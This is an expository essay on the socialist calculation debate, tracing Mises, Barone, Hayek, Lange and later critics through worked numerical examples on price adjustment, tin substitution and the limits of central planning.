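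Peter Boettke and Peter Leeson, economists at George Mason University, argue instead in *Socialism: Still Impossible After All These Years* that Caplan misunderstood the word "impossible". Socialists of Mises's time wanted common ownership as a means to produce far more than capitalism could and eventually to abolish scarcity. On their reading, Mises claimed that common ownership could not achieve this. They treat how much damage socialism would do as a separate, empirical question. They compare the law of demand, which they regard as known by reasoning. It implies that people buy fewer shoes when the price rises, but not how many fewer. Families that share everything without disaster are no exception to Mises's claim, because they are not trying to produce unprecedented wealth. Gordon admires this paper but disagrees with its account of what Mises meant by "impossible".

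Boettke and Leeson are right to separate the existence of a loss from its size. But they claim less than Mises seemed to. Their argument doesn't refute a socialist who would be content with a modest standard of living. It also depends on the size of the loss, although they say it doesn't. They define rational allocation so strictly that an economy falls short of it whenever a resource goes to a less urgent use while a more urgent want goes unmet. Planners could fall a little short of this standard and still produce a great deal, and real markets fall short of it too. If *L* is 5, the socialist economy still produces 95. Concluding that it could not achieve advanced production requires assuming that *L* is large.

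The argument still fails if we take the socialist promise literally, as the end of all scarcity. Socialism couldn't keep that promise, but neither could any other system, with or without prices. Komendarczyk and colleagues prove that time is scarce for anyone who has two different things they could be doing.

Caplan therefore shows that Mises's theory, even if its premises are true, doesn't establish that the lack of prices is fatal. His argument is still compatible with a very large loss. Boettke and Leeson show that, on the same premises, planners could not keep a promise of perfect allocation. The size of the loss is an empirical question, and the two sides disagree about that too. In a summary on Econlib (2006), Caplan wrote that there was no good evidence that the lack of calculation was the main reason socialist economies failed. Boettke and Leeson think it may have been, but concede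 that nobody can separate its effects from those of poor incentives in the Soviet record.

### Hayek's break with apriorism

Hayek raised a doubt about the other half of the comparison, the market. In *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), he agreed that we can know the logic of one person's choices by reasoning alone. If we know what a farmer wants and what she believes about prices, soil and weather, we can work out what she should plant. But an economy is in equilibrium only if many people's plans fit together. The farmer's plans must match what her customers intend to buy and what other farmers intend to grow, so these people must have roughly correct beliefs about one another.

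Suppose onions are expensive this year and a hundred farmers all decide to plant them. Each has reasoned correctly from this year's price, but together they grow far too many. The next year they may all abandon onions and cause a shortage, or they may learn to allow for what the others will do. We cannot deduce which will happen from the logic of choice, because it starts from people's beliefs and doesn't explain how they acquire them. Hayek concluded that the claim that markets tend towards equilibrium is an empirical claim about how people learn.

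Hayek said much later that he had written "Economics and Knowledge" partly to persuade Mises, gently, that the theory of markets was not a priori. By his account, Mises accepted the argument but saw no conflict with his own position. The two positions can be reconciled only if Mises claimed certainty about individuals' choices but not about how those choices fit together. Among later Austrian economists, Israel Kirzner thought that entrepreneurs generally move markets towards equilibrium by noticing and correcting errors, while Ludwig Lachmann doubted that they do so reliably, because new changes keep upsetting people's expectations.

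This matters for the 1920 argument because Mises was comparing two systems. Prices help the owner of a steelworks only if they roughly reflect what people want and what is available, which depends on how well buyers and sellers learn from their mistakes. How well a planning office could learn from shortages and surpluses is the same kind of question. In the preface to his essay collection *Individualism and Economic Order*, Hayek (1948) described his three papers on socialist calculation as in some measure an application of the ideas in the 1937 essay and others like it, but added that he had not quite seen them that way when he wrote them.

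## How did the debate turn into a question about solving equations?

Early in the twentieth century, some economists described markets without including learning. They wrote an equation for every market, stating that supply equals demand, and looked for a general equilibrium, which is a set of prices that satisfies all the equations at once. This description assumes that everybody's wants and every method of production are already known, so a planner seems to need only to solve the equations. According to *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014), which takes the Austrian side, the argument that socialism and capitalism share the same equations was first used by economists to refute socialists, who later used it to defend socialism.

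### Barone's ministry

In *The Ministry of Production in the Collectivist State* (1908), the Italian economist Enrico Barone imagined a ministry that runs production using state-owned resources. It announces the rates at which people can exchange their work for goods, and each person reports what they would buy and supply at those rates. The ministry also divides the income from the state's resources among the citizens by any rule it chooses.

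The ministry wants the greatest collective welfare. Barone saw that no set of rates could be best for every citizen, so he used a weaker test. The ministry should keep adjusting until any further change would take more from the losers than it gives the winners. Suppose people value another loaf of bread at 10, and the labour and land needed to make it are worth 8 in other uses. Baking it adds 2 in value, so the ministry should expand baking until price equals cost. If it can lower the cost by using a little more of one input and less of another, it should do that too.

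These two conditions, minimum cost and prices equal to cost, also hold under free competition. Barone concluded that the equations of the two systems are the same, and that prices, wages, rent and interest would all return under socialism, "though maybe with other names". Socialists who wanted to count only labour as a cost would have to set the price of state-owned land at zero. The system already had as many equations as unknowns, so each extra equation would force the ministry to give up one of the conditions for greatest welfare. (Matching the number of equations to the number of unknowns doesn't prove that a solution exists. The equations *x* + *y* = 1 and *x* + *y* = 2 have none.)

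Solving the equations was harder than writing them down, because the ministry would need the technical coefficients, the amounts of each input that go into one unit of a good. If these were known and fixed, Barone thought, finding the prices on paper would be "a tremendous—a gigantic—work" but not an impossible one. But producers can often combine inputs in different ways, and Barone called it "frankly inconceivable" that a ministry could work out the cheapest way in advance. It would have to experiment on a very large scale, because the savings often come from the size of the enterprise. A small trial kiln, for example, may not reveal what cement would cost from a works ten times the usual size. Some experiments would fail, so socialism could not avoid the waste that its supporters blamed on competition.

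Barone therefore saw the arithmetic as only part of the difficulty. A faster calculator would help with the gigantic calculations, but it could not supply a coefficient that nobody had yet measured.

### How many equations?

Barone's compatriot Vilfredo Pareto had counted the equations for a tiny economy, in a passage that Hayek quoted in 1940. With 100 people and 700 goods there are 70,699 equations, one for each unknown. The unknowns are 70,000 quantities, one for each person and good, and 699 prices, because one good serves as the unit for pricing the rest. Pareto thought that solving even this many equations was beyond algebra in practice. With 40 million people and, say, 5,000 goods, there would be about 200 billion. He concluded that if anyone really knew all these equations, the only way to solve them would be to watch what the market did.

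Lionel Robbins, Hayek's colleague at the London School of Economics, wrote in his 1934 book *The Great Depression* that the problem could be solved on paper but not in practice. He argued that planners would need millions of equations, based on even more calculations, and that the information would be out of date before they finished.

Hayek's fullest statement about the equations is in his 1935 essay on the state of the debate. He was answering Dickinson and two Americans, Fred Taylor and W. C. Roper, who had argued that planners with complete knowledge of the data could work out the right prices and quantities. Hayek agreed that this was "not an impossibility in the sense that it is logically contradictory", but he called it "humanly impracticable and impossible" and gave four reasons.

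Hayek began with the inventory the planners would need. Two identical machines in different towns, or in different states of wear, are different goods to anyone deciding how to use them, so the inventory would need almost as many entries as there are objects. The planners would also need to know every useful technique. Much of this knowledge isn't written down, because it consists of an engineer's ability to find a solution when a new problem comes up. Finally, they would need a list of what consumers would buy at every possible combination of prices, continually revised as tastes changed. Hayek thought that merely assembling these data was beyond human capacity.

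Hayek turned to the calculation only after that. He put the number of goods "at least in the hundreds of thousands", with an equation for each, and said that nobody could solve them in a lifetime with the means known in 1935. He expected the objection that a rough answer would be enough, since markets never reach equilibrium either, and answered that markets at least react to the small local changes that planners would have to ignore to keep the calculation manageable.

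Dickinson's estimate was very different. In a 1939 book, he still thought that "two or three thousand" equations would be enough, presumably because he grouped goods more broadly. But by then he had given up on the method because the data fed into any "equation-machine" would keep changing.

### Lange's procedure

Lange's reply in 1936 was that nobody had to write the equations down, because a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. In his scheme, consumers spend their incomes freely and workers choose their jobs, so markets set wages and the prices of consumer goods. The procedure for everything else goes like this:

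1. The board posts a price for every capital good and natural resource. Any starting prices will do.
2. Managers treat the posted prices as fixed and choose the method of production with the lowest average cost.
3. They expand output until marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, equals the price. The directors of each industry follow a similar rule when they decide how much equipment it should have.
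4. The board looks for shortages and surpluses. It raises the price of anything that is short and lowers the price of anything left over.
5. Managers respond to the new prices, and the board repeats the procedure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that at a price of *p* the users of steel want 200 − 2*p* tonnes and the mills, following the rule, make 3*p* tonnes. The board knows neither formula. It posts a price of 30, users ask for 140 tonnes, and the mills make 90, leaving a shortage of 50. If the board raises the price by a tenth of the shortage, to 35, the shortage falls to 25. Repeating the step raises the price to 37.5 and cuts the shortage to 12.5. The price approaches 40, where users ask for 120 tonnes and the mills make 120.

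But the size of the adjustment matters. A board that changed the price by half the shortage or surplus would raise it from 30 to 55, create a surplus of 75 tonnes, then cut the price to 17.5, moving further from 40 each time. Lange admitted three decades later that he had assumed the procedure would converge.

Boettke and colleagues quote Heilbroner's recollection of learning about Lange's scheme as a student in the 1930s. He learned that the board could just watch the stocks in its warehouses, without the enormous amount of information Mises had said it would need.

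### Mises on the equations

Mises gave his view of the equations in a paper published in French in 1938. His English version, *The Equations of Mathematical Economics and the Problem of Economic Calculation*, was not published until 2000. He agreed with Hayek that the task was too large for an administration "composed of mere human beings", and thought that hundreds of thousands of equations was far too low an estimate. He said that nobody disputed this, but Dickinson disputed it a year later.

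His main objection was that the equations describe prices in an imaginary state, where every adjustment has finished and nobody has any reason to change their plans. To use them, planners would have to know what people will want in that state, and wants will change before the economy reaches it. Even today's wants are mostly hidden. In the steel example, an observer of a market at equilibrium sees a price of 40 and sales of 120 tonnes, which is one point on each curve, but not how much steel people would buy at 30. Mises also said that the equations don't show how to reach the final state, whereas the people running an economy need to know only "the next step".

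No amount of computing power can answer this objection, which is a good one against a ministry that tries to solve for equilibrium directly. It is weaker against Lange's board, which does not need to know either curve and adjusts prices step by step from their current levels. It also does not rule out a plan that starts from today's stocks and a forecast of next year's needs. Owners have to forecast too, and Mises granted for the sake of argument that a socialist director would know as much about the future as they do. He thought owners still had an advantage because market prices already include everybody's forecasts.

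### Hayek's objections to the board

Hayek reviewed Lange's essay and Dickinson's book together in 1940. He granted that trial and error could approach equilibrium if conditions stayed the same. But conditions change all the time, so the two systems have to be compared by how quickly and completely they adjust. In a market, the people who notice a change can alter a price at once. A planning board has to wait for reports, check them, settle contradictions and then notify every manager. Neither Lange nor Dickinson had said how long a posted price would last.

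The board's prices would also be too coarse. It could post one price for a class of goods, but not a separate price for each place, quality and moment, so a manager would have no reason to pay extra to relieve a sudden local shortage. And much of heavy industry makes ships, buildings and machines to order, so the board would have no stock to watch and would have to examine the estimates for each contract.

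Hayek's strongest objection is to Lange's instruction that managers produce at the lowest cost. Lange treated costs as facts that a manager can look up, but Hayek replied that somebody has to discover the cheapest method, "sometimes almost from day to day", and that the person who discovers it is often not the one already in charge. In a market, a newcomer with a better method can undercut the established firm. Under Lange's scheme, the newcomer must first convince the board that the method is cheaper. To check whether a manager has followed the instruction, the board must also work out what that manager could have done instead.

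Investment raises the same difficulty. The board would lend capital to managers who own nothing and so cannot repay it if they fail. It would bear all the risk and have to judge every large project itself, which is the central planning Lange's scheme was supposed to avoid.

Hayek also made a weaker argument, comparing Lange's method to trying to solve equations too complex to calculate by putting in arbitrary values and "trying about until the proper solution was found". But guessing and correcting is a standard way to solve large systems of equations, as in the steel example on a small scale. His complaint that the values keep changing is fairer.

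Lange did not answer these objections in print for many years. Kowalik (1987) notes in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that Lange wrote almost nothing on the theory of socialism between 1938 and 1947, apart from a short review of Dickinson's book.

### Lange's computer

In 1967 Lange wrote that his task would now be much simpler, because planners could put the equations into a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. He wrote that it was slow and might swing back and forth without settling, and that each price change along the way helped some people and hurt others.

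He did not propose to abolish the market. He granted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that markets for consumer goods already existed in socialist countries and could be used to check the computers' forecasts. He thought computers would be most useful for long-term investment, where current prices were a poor guide.

Lange's reply is reasonable as an answer to the argument about the number of equations, but it gives up the main attraction of his earlier scheme. When the board posted a price of 30 for steel, it needed to learn only one number, the shortage of 50 tonnes. To find the price of 40 without any trials, a computer needs the two formulas, 200 − 2*p* and 3*p*. Somebody has to collect or estimate such formulas for every good, and Hayek had described this work in 1935 as a step that comes before the calculation. In his 1967 essay, Lange does not explain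 how planners would do it.

### Did Hayek retreat?

In a passage that Mises Wire reprints, Lange wrote that Hayek and Robbins had abandoned the essential point of Mises's position and "retreated to a second line of defence". On his reading, Mises had called socialist calculation impossible, while Hayek and Robbins admitted that it was possible in principle and doubted only that it could be done in practice.

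After the war, the usual account became that Barone had refuted Mises, Hayek had fallen back on practical difficulties, and Lange had removed them. A 1948 survey by the American economist Abram Bergson helped establish this account. The order of events fits it poorly, since Barone wrote twelve years before Mises.

Hayek rejected the charge in 1940. He said that only socialists had ever denied that the same formal principles ought to apply under socialism, and that Mises had asked whether planners could apply them without a market. Critics of socialism had made new arguments because socialists had proposed new schemes, he argued, and if anyone had retreated it was the socialists, who had once promised to do without prices and competition. According to *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), Mises similarly regarded their turn to competition as an admission of final defeat.

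Don Lavoie revived this defence in *Critique of the Standard Account of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (1981) and his 1985 book *Rivalry and Central Planning*. He argued that Mises and Hayek had always seen the market as a process in which rivals discover things, and that they later restated the same case more clearly. Their opponents and later historians misread them because they thought in terms of equilibrium. *On the Hermeneutics Debate* credits Lavoie with showing that Lange and his ally Abba Lerner never really addressed the Austrians' chief concerns.

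In *The Economic Calculation Debate*, Kirzner agrees that there was no retreat but thinks the Austrians came to understand their own position by arguing for it. He concedes that someone reading Mises's 1920 article for the first time could easily conclude that market prices are always close to equilibrium. Mises didn't warn there that prices may mislead people into incompatible plans, or that a good may sell at two prices in the same market.

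The consensus that Lavoie created has weakened since 2010. Boettke and colleagues, who defend it, discuss two critics. Foley, who sees Mises as a writer about computing capacity, also argues that the whole debate left out the social relations in which people produce. Boettke and colleagues object that he judges the debate by equilibrium theory, which Lavoie had warned against. Lopes, in a 2021 article, judges planning by standard welfare economics and, according to Boettke and colleagues, treats the Austrian critique as cover for a political ideology. They are not neutral, since Boettke calls Lavoie his "teacher, mentor, and friend". But neither criticism, as they describe it, settles whether Hayek changed Mises's argument, because a reader would still have to compare what the two men wrote, even if they had political motives.

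The texts partly support both sides. Mises wrote in 1920 that prices for capital goods can arise only from exchange between owners. Hayek accepted in 1935 that numbers serving as prices could, without contradiction, come from a calculation. That is a concession, at least to Lange's wider sense of "price". Mises noticed the difference, complaining in 1938 that Hayek had treated the planners' ignorance of future wants as a practical complication when it was a "fundamental and insuperable obstacle". But Lange was wrong to suggest that only the practical difficulty of solving equations remained. Most of Hayek's 1935 argument is about data, and it comes before the equations.

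### Which passages depend on computing power?

A fast enough computer would answer Pareto's count of the equations, Robbins's point about solving millions of them in time, and Hayek's claim that the calculation would take longer than a lifetime. It would also do the gigantic work on paper that Barone described. These claims are about what people could calculate with the methods of their day, so none is a hardness assumption in the modern sense, which would be that no fast algorithm can exist. Hayek even added that no one would want to rule out the possibility that a solution might yet be found.

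Hayek's 1940 complaints about slow and coarse prices depend partly on technology. A board connected to every warehouse could change its prices each minute and post many more of them. But it would still need truthful reports, and it would have no stock to watch for goods built to order, such as a bridge.

Computing power alone does not answer Barone's objection about experiments, Mises's about the wants of an imaginary future, or Hayek's about unrecorded skill, newcomers with cheaper methods and managers who risk other people's capital. Each objection concerns something that planners would have to find out or judge before they had any equations to solve. Hayek made this kind of obstacle the centre of his 1945 essay. In 1935 he had presented obtaining the data and doing the calculation as separate obstacles, either of which would stop the planners, so his conclusion could still hold even if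 the calculation became possible.

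## What is Hayek's knowledge argument, and does it beg the question?

Hayek began *The Use of Knowledge in Society* by conceding that planners who knew everyone's preferences and every available means of production would face only a problem of logic. Economists had already worked out the main condition for a solution, which is that the rate at which one resource can replace another must be the same in all their uses. For example, one factory might be able to replace a tonne of steel with 20 more hours of labour, while another could save 40 hours with an extra tonne. Moving a tonne from the first to the second leaves output unchanged and frees 20 hours. Planners with all the facts would keep making such moves until the two rates were equal.

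This concession sets computation aside. Hayek's objection here was that nobody ever has all the facts, which would be just as true of planners with an unlimited computer. He didn't argue that the answer would take too long to find, although that can happen even when an answer follows from known facts. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he even said that an economy could produce more than the market does if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were available at one point for entry into a computer.

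Hayek hadn't entirely dropped the older objection, though his knowledge argument doesn't depend on it. In *Information and Economics* (1997), Cockshott and Cottrell point out that in a note in *The Counter-Revolution of Science* he still appeals to Pareto and the French economist Augustin Cournot, who thought solving the equations was infeasible in practice.

### The premises of the 1945 essay

Without the equations, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

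1. The knowledge that people need in order to use resources well is dispersed among many of them, in fragments that are incomplete and often contradict one another.
2. Some of this knowledge cannot reach a central planner in a usable form and in time.
3. Market prices pass on enough information for people to fit their decisions to everyone else's.
4. Therefore markets use more of the available knowledge than central planners can.

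Hayek added that whichever system makes fuller use of knowledge is likely to be more efficient. He was thinking mainly of "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing about an idle machine or a surplus stock. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. He was willing to leave scientific knowledge to a committee of experts.

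The conclusion is a comparison. Prices lose information too, so the argument works only if planners would lose more.

### The tin example

Hayek illustrates the third premise with the example of tin. A source of tin disappears somewhere in the world, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Either way, less is left for existing users, and the price rises.

Suppose the price of tin rises from 20 to 25 a kilo (the figures are invented). Saving a kilo of tin would cost a solder maker 22 by switching to another metal, a cannery 24 by switching to glass, and a bearing maker 60. The first two cut back and the third keeps buying. The tin goes to the firm that would find it most expensive to replace, although none of the three knows the others' costs or why the price rose. An official who ordered each firm to use a tenth less would make the bearing maker spend 60 to save a kilo that the solder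 maker could have saved for 22.

The effects then spread as the cannery buys more glass, which raises the price of glass and leads some of its users to look for substitutes. Hayek compared these people to an engineer watching a few dials. Tens of thousands of them would use less tin without anyone ordering them to, and perhaps only a handful would know the cause. The higher tin price also gives them a reason to act, which a bulletin asking people to save tin would not. Econlib lists this combination of signal and incentive among the useful features of prices.

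The example assumes that the news gets into the price and travels from one market to the next. Hayek explained this by saying that people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". He had considered what this requires in *Economics and knowledge* (Hayek, 1937). He thought one condition was probably that each possible use of a resource is known to someone who owns some of it and is using it for something else. He knew of no real attempt to work out the conditions in full. His confidence in markets came partly from observing that prices tend to correspond to costs.

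### Do prices tell buyers enough?

Cockshott and Cottrell object that a tin buyer needs to know why the price has risen. If the miners are on strike, tin will soon be cheap again, but if the best deposits are running out, it will not, and today's price is the same in both cases. Switching to glass might require the cannery to spend 300,000 on new equipment, which would save 100,000 a year for as long as tin stays at its new price. The equipment would save a million if that price lasts ten years, but only 25,000 if the strike ends after three months.

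This is a good objection to what Hayek wrote. He was right that it makes no difference whether supply has fallen or demand has risen. But he also said that users need to know only that some of their tin is now more profitably employed elsewhere, and this is false for anyone deciding on a long-lived investment. He was more careful in his 1937 paper, where he called current prices and expectations of future prices "only a very small section of the problem of knowledge" and complained that economic theory had little to say about institutions such as the press, which also communicate knowledge.

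Futures markets provide part of the answer. The cannery can use the price of tin for delivery in a year to judge roughly how long better-informed traders expect the shortage to last. Cockshott and Cottrell set these markets aside as few and highly specialised, and most machines do outlast the contracts. But planners would also have to guess how long the strike will last, and Cockshott and Cottrell accept that some promising projects would fail under planning too. Their objection therefore shows that prices alone are not enough, but not that a market, where people also read the news and talk to their suppliers, uses less knowledge than a plan.

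The American economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found another limit in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose a trader must spend 1,000 to find out whether a tin mine is exhausted. If the price immediately and fully reflected the answer, everyone else could learn it from the price for free, and the trader could never earn back the 1,000. Nobody would then investigate, so the price would have no discovery to reflect. When information costs money to obtain, prices therefore cannot reflect all of it, because if they did, nobody would profit from looking for it.

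Hayek could accept this, because he said that the adjustments are "probably never 'perfect'". Some of his followers would question the method instead. Grossman and Stiglitz used an equilibrium model, and the essay *Knowledge, Discovery, and Prices* maintains that such models do not deal easily with imperfect knowledge. Stiglitz did not defend central planning either. Cockshott and Cottrell quote his 1994 remark that Hayek had "rightly criticized" it because planners could never have the information they needed.

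The American statistician Cosma Shalizi asks how many markets full coordination would require. In the standard theory, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu developed in the 1950s, full coordination is guaranteed only if each good has a separate market for every combination of place, date and possible circumstances. An umbrella in Leeds next Tuesday if it rains is a different good from the same umbrella if it stays dry. With 1,000 goods, 10 towns, 365 days and 100 possible courses of events, there would be 365 million markets. In *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, Shalizi suggests that full coordination may just replace one planner's impossible knowledge problem with unbearable trading costs among a huge number of people. He wonders whether there is a precise trade-off between the two, but calls the idea "seriously underbaked".

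This counts against anyone who says that real markets find the best possible allocation, but Lavoie did not say that. In a passage that *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017) reprints, he wrote that markets can never attain full coordination but use more knowledge than any one person or organisation can command. Shalizi likewise accepts that an incomplete set of markets might do better than a poorly informed planner.

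### "A single mind"

The charge of begging the question concerns the second premise, that some important knowledge cannot reach the centre. Hayek needs this premise because the dispersal of knowledge alone doesn't establish his conclusion. Nobody knows everyone's date of birth, for example, but a government can easily keep a register of them. If Hayek had only asserted the premise, he would have assumed most of what he set out to prove.

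Hayek's best-known sentence comes close to begging the question. He wrote that the data of the economy are never "given" to a single mind and never can be. If he meant one human brain, this is obviously true, but no socialist ever proposed otherwise. Cockshott and Cottrell remark that not even Stalin's most devoted admirers claimed that he drew up the five-year plans himself. A planning office has many workers, and most of its information is in files and computers rather than in anyone's head.

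They are right that the sentence proves nothing about such an office. Hayek did like the image. Mises Canada's *Engineers and Planners* reproduces a passage in which he says that engineers can apply their rules only after somebody has brought all the circumstances under the control of "a single brain". But he also wrote about central boards and planning bodies. He argued that their files would be inadequate because planners would have to rely on statistics, and statisticians produce totals by ignoring differences of place and quality. A planner who reads that a region has 500 lorries doesn't learn that one of them is idle in Leeds until noon.

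That is true of totals by definition, but an office that kept a separate record for every lorry would not need totals. Cockshott and Cottrell give the example of SABRE, the computerised booking system that helped American Airlines become the world's largest airline in the 1970s. Such systems let a travel agent find an empty seat on a flight between almost any two cities, and an empty seat is much like Hayek's half-empty steamer. The argument from statistics, which was strong against the planners of 1945, is much weaker against planners who can collect individual records.

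A central record may even help when people's fragments of knowledge conflict. To show how hard the planner's task is, Cafe Hayek describes a merchant who expects to sell wiring to a factory and doesn't know that the ship carrying it is late. But an office that received reports from both the merchant and the ship would notice the conflict before the merchant did.

So the second premise needs better support. Hayek and his followers have offered three other reasons for it: much knowledge is tacit, it goes out of date quickly, and some of it exists only because firms compete.

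### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. The phrase comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that we know more than we can tell. Hayek's 1945 essay doesn't use the phrase, though it mentions how much people still have to learn on the job after their training. Howes (2020), in *F.A. Hayek on the Discovery Use and Transmission of Knowledge*, includes familiarity with particular colleagues and customers in this knowledge, and observes that much of it remains unspoken even inside a firm.

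Whether people can put a skill into words is an empirical question, and the answer may change. A baker who once judged an oven by feel can now write down a temperature, and software may use recorded examples to learn some skills that nobody has explained. If we called knowledge tacit only when it cannot reach a planner, the claim that planners lack tacit knowledge would be true by definition, but it would not show that production depends on any such knowledge.

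This claim also does not establish the conclusion by itself. A mechanic who can hear that a bearing is about to fail can replace it without explaining the sound to central planners. Cockshott and Cottrell argue that a factory under central planning could use such knowledge in drawing up its own schedule, just as a plant owned by a large company does. They concede the British economist Alec Nove's point that factories without market links to one another cannot know exactly which products their customers need unless the planners tell them.

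Hayek expected planners to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", but he added that this person also needs to know how scarce things are elsewhere. A mechanic can hear that a bearing will fail within a month, but not whether another factory needs the last spare more urgently. Tacit knowledge is thus a strong reason to delegate decisions, but it is a reason to have markets only if nothing except market prices can guide the people who make those decisions. Lange denied that only market prices could do this. Lavoie wrote in 1986, in a passage that Cafe Hayek quotes, that without prices people would find economical methods of production "only by the most bizarre accident". That would be true if they had to choose at random, but an argument against planning has to show that they would have no better guide.

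Markets also leave some know-how unused. A firm may see that a competitor produces more cheaply but be unable to learn how, because the competitor keeps its methods secret. Cockshott and Cottrell suggest that planners could send managers from the best factories to advise the others. This would spread know-how faster, though it might weaken the incentive to develop new methods.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

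Hayek thought economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". He said the supply of goods looks steady in the statistics because people keep making small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver. A planner who learned of these failures a week later would be too late to help.

This is the most plainly empirical of the three reasons. Suppose a lorry with room for another ten crates leaves at noon. The centre can use that knowledge if reporting the space and receiving an instruction takes a minute, but not if it takes a day. Planners can use a piece of knowledge only if it can be reported to them, and they can work out a response and send it back, before the opportunity passes. Better communications shorten the delay, so fewer facts are out of reach for this reason. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026), which applies Hayek's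 argument to software companies, likewise separates the problem of reaction time from that of collecting the facts.

Cockshott and Cottrell argue that the point counts against markets. They say that prices change only when goods move, so a market tries out one state of the economy at a time, whereas a computer could compare many plans before anybody moves anything. The computer does have this advantage if it has the facts, but they exaggerate how slowly prices change. A trader who hears that a tin mine has closed can raise the price of tin before any shipment fails to arrive.

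### Knowledge that only competition produces

The third reason is the most far-reaching because it concerns facts that nobody could report even if they wanted to. In his 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used". Nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. He added that much of people's useful knowledge is an ability to notice opportunities, and that they can use this ability well only when they can see from prices where to look.

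For example, a brickmaker may never have thought about the heat escaping from her kiln. Then fuel doubles in price, a rival undercuts her, and she finds a way to dry bricks with the waste heat. If planners had surveyed her the year before, she could not have told them about this method, because she didn't know it yet. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) distinguishes this creation of new knowledge from the use of knowledge people already have, and market liberals credit competition with both.

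This is an empirical claim about what makes people search. It would be false if public laboratories, prizes or bonuses led to as many discoveries as rivalry does. A planning board could also raise the price of fuel, which might be enough to make the brickmaker think about her kiln. But the board would not threaten her with a rival, and it would first have to know that fuel had become scarcer.

Lavoie put the point more strongly. In *National Economic Planning* (1985), quoted in AdamSmithWorks' *Extras* (2023), he wrote that "in the relevant sense of the term, the data do not exist". He explained that the knowledge exists in the minds of millions of people, but not as explicit pieces of information that an agency could collect. He said the whole argument "crucially depends" on this difference between knowledge and data. His claim is therefore closer to the one about tacit knowledge than to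 Hayek's point about discovery.

AdamSmithWorks adds that shoppers often find out what they prefer only when they have to pay for it. Cockshott and Cottrell agree, noting that many people can't plan their Christmas shopping until they see what is in the shops. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that planners don't need to know preferences in advance and can watch what sells. This seems right for consumer goods, as long as there are shops, but watching sales doesn't help planners discover a better way to run a kiln.

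An even stronger recent version, in The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate*, holds that the data do not exist unless people buy and sell the means of production. If "data" means market prices, the claim is true by definition, but it leaves open whether planners could manage with something else. If "data" means all the relevant facts, the claim is false, since a kiln burns the same amount of fuel whoever owns it. The claim could also mean that some important facts would remain undiscovered without such trade, but that is Hayek's empirical claim again, which needs evidence.

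Hayek had criticised a similar mistake in 1937. Economists claimed to show that markets reach equilibrium, but they started from a perfect market in which everybody already knows everything relevant. He called this an "apparent proof of what is already assumed". Someone who defines economic knowledge as whatever only a market can reveal makes the same mistake in reverse. The 1945 essay avoids this because its second premise is a claim about the world that could be false. But it gives that premise too little support, relying on an argument about statistics that later technology has weakened.

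### Can anyone check the comparison?

In 1968 Hayek said that the theory's validity "can never be empirically verified" in the cases that matter. When we use competition to find facts nobody knows, we cannot tell afterwards what share of the discoverable facts it has found. An experimenter could set up an artificial market and hide facts he already knew, but Hayek thought the result would be of little interest. He said we can test only whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others, and he believed that the history of civilisation "answers emphatically in the affirmative".

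Hayek compared the case for competition to the case for science, whose methods we trust because they have given better results than the alternatives. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on historical evidence, which is hard to interpret because societies differ in many ways besides their use of competition.

*Epistemic problems in Hayek's defence of free markets* (Benson, 2024) raises a related difficulty. When a factory pollutes a farmer's land, the market creates opportunities for the factory's owner and customers but takes some away from the farmer. On Hayek's own assumptions, nobody can compare the opportunities gained and lost to know whether people gain overall, because the relevant facts about people's plans and circumstances are dispersed, changing and partly tacit. Hayek's defenders therefore cannot know that a lightly regulated market does better than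 a more regulated one.

Benson grants that rough comparisons remain possible. We don't need detailed knowledge of everybody's plans to see that climate change is potentially costlier than litter on a footpath. He is also discussing the choice between more and less regulation. The differences between markets and complete central planning may be large enough to see. But his criticism shows that strengthening the second premise creates a problem. If the knowledge is so inaccessible that no observer can even estimate its effects, then no observer can say which system uses it better.

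### Planning inside firms

Large companies already plan without using a price for every internal transaction. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that markets are costly to use because people have to find out prices and negotiate contracts. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

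Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, thought economists paid too little attention to such organisations. In a 1991 article he imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would report large green areas with red lines between them, and might be surprised to hear anyone call this a market economy.

Knowledge is dispersed inside firms too. Gogoll summarises the advice that the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave in 1995, which was to give each decision to the people whose knowledge is hard to transfer. The people at the top then have the problem of controlling how others use that power. Companies with hundreds of thousands of employees operate despite this problem, so dispersed knowledge does not make all large-scale planning impossible.

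Hayek gave a partial answer in 1945, writing that even a large, highly mechanised plant keeps going because it can draw on the market for all sorts of unexpected needs, from roof tiles to stationery. A company's planners also rely on outside prices, as Mises had said public enterprises do. The planners of a whole economy would have no outside market to draw on, except through foreign trade.

Coase's theory explains why firms stop growing, but not at what size. If computers make internal planning cheaper relative to trading, firms should become larger, but computers also make trading cheaper. The theory doesn't imply that firms must always stay smaller than a whole economy. Every existing firm developed in an economy with market prices, so even the largest is poor evidence of what planners could do without them.

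### One argument or two?

Hayek presented his essay as support for Mises, whose thesis, he recalled, people had first greeted "with a howl of derision". He used the knowledge argument to answer Joseph Schumpeter, an economist who had also trained in Vienna. Schumpeter had written that when consumers value consumer goods, they thereby value the means of production as well. Hayek replied that the value of tin also depends on how much tin there is, and that its value would follow only for a mind that knew all of these facts. (Strictly speaking, two facts can imply a third even if nobody knows them both. But somebody has to bring them together to draw the conclusion, which was his practical point.)

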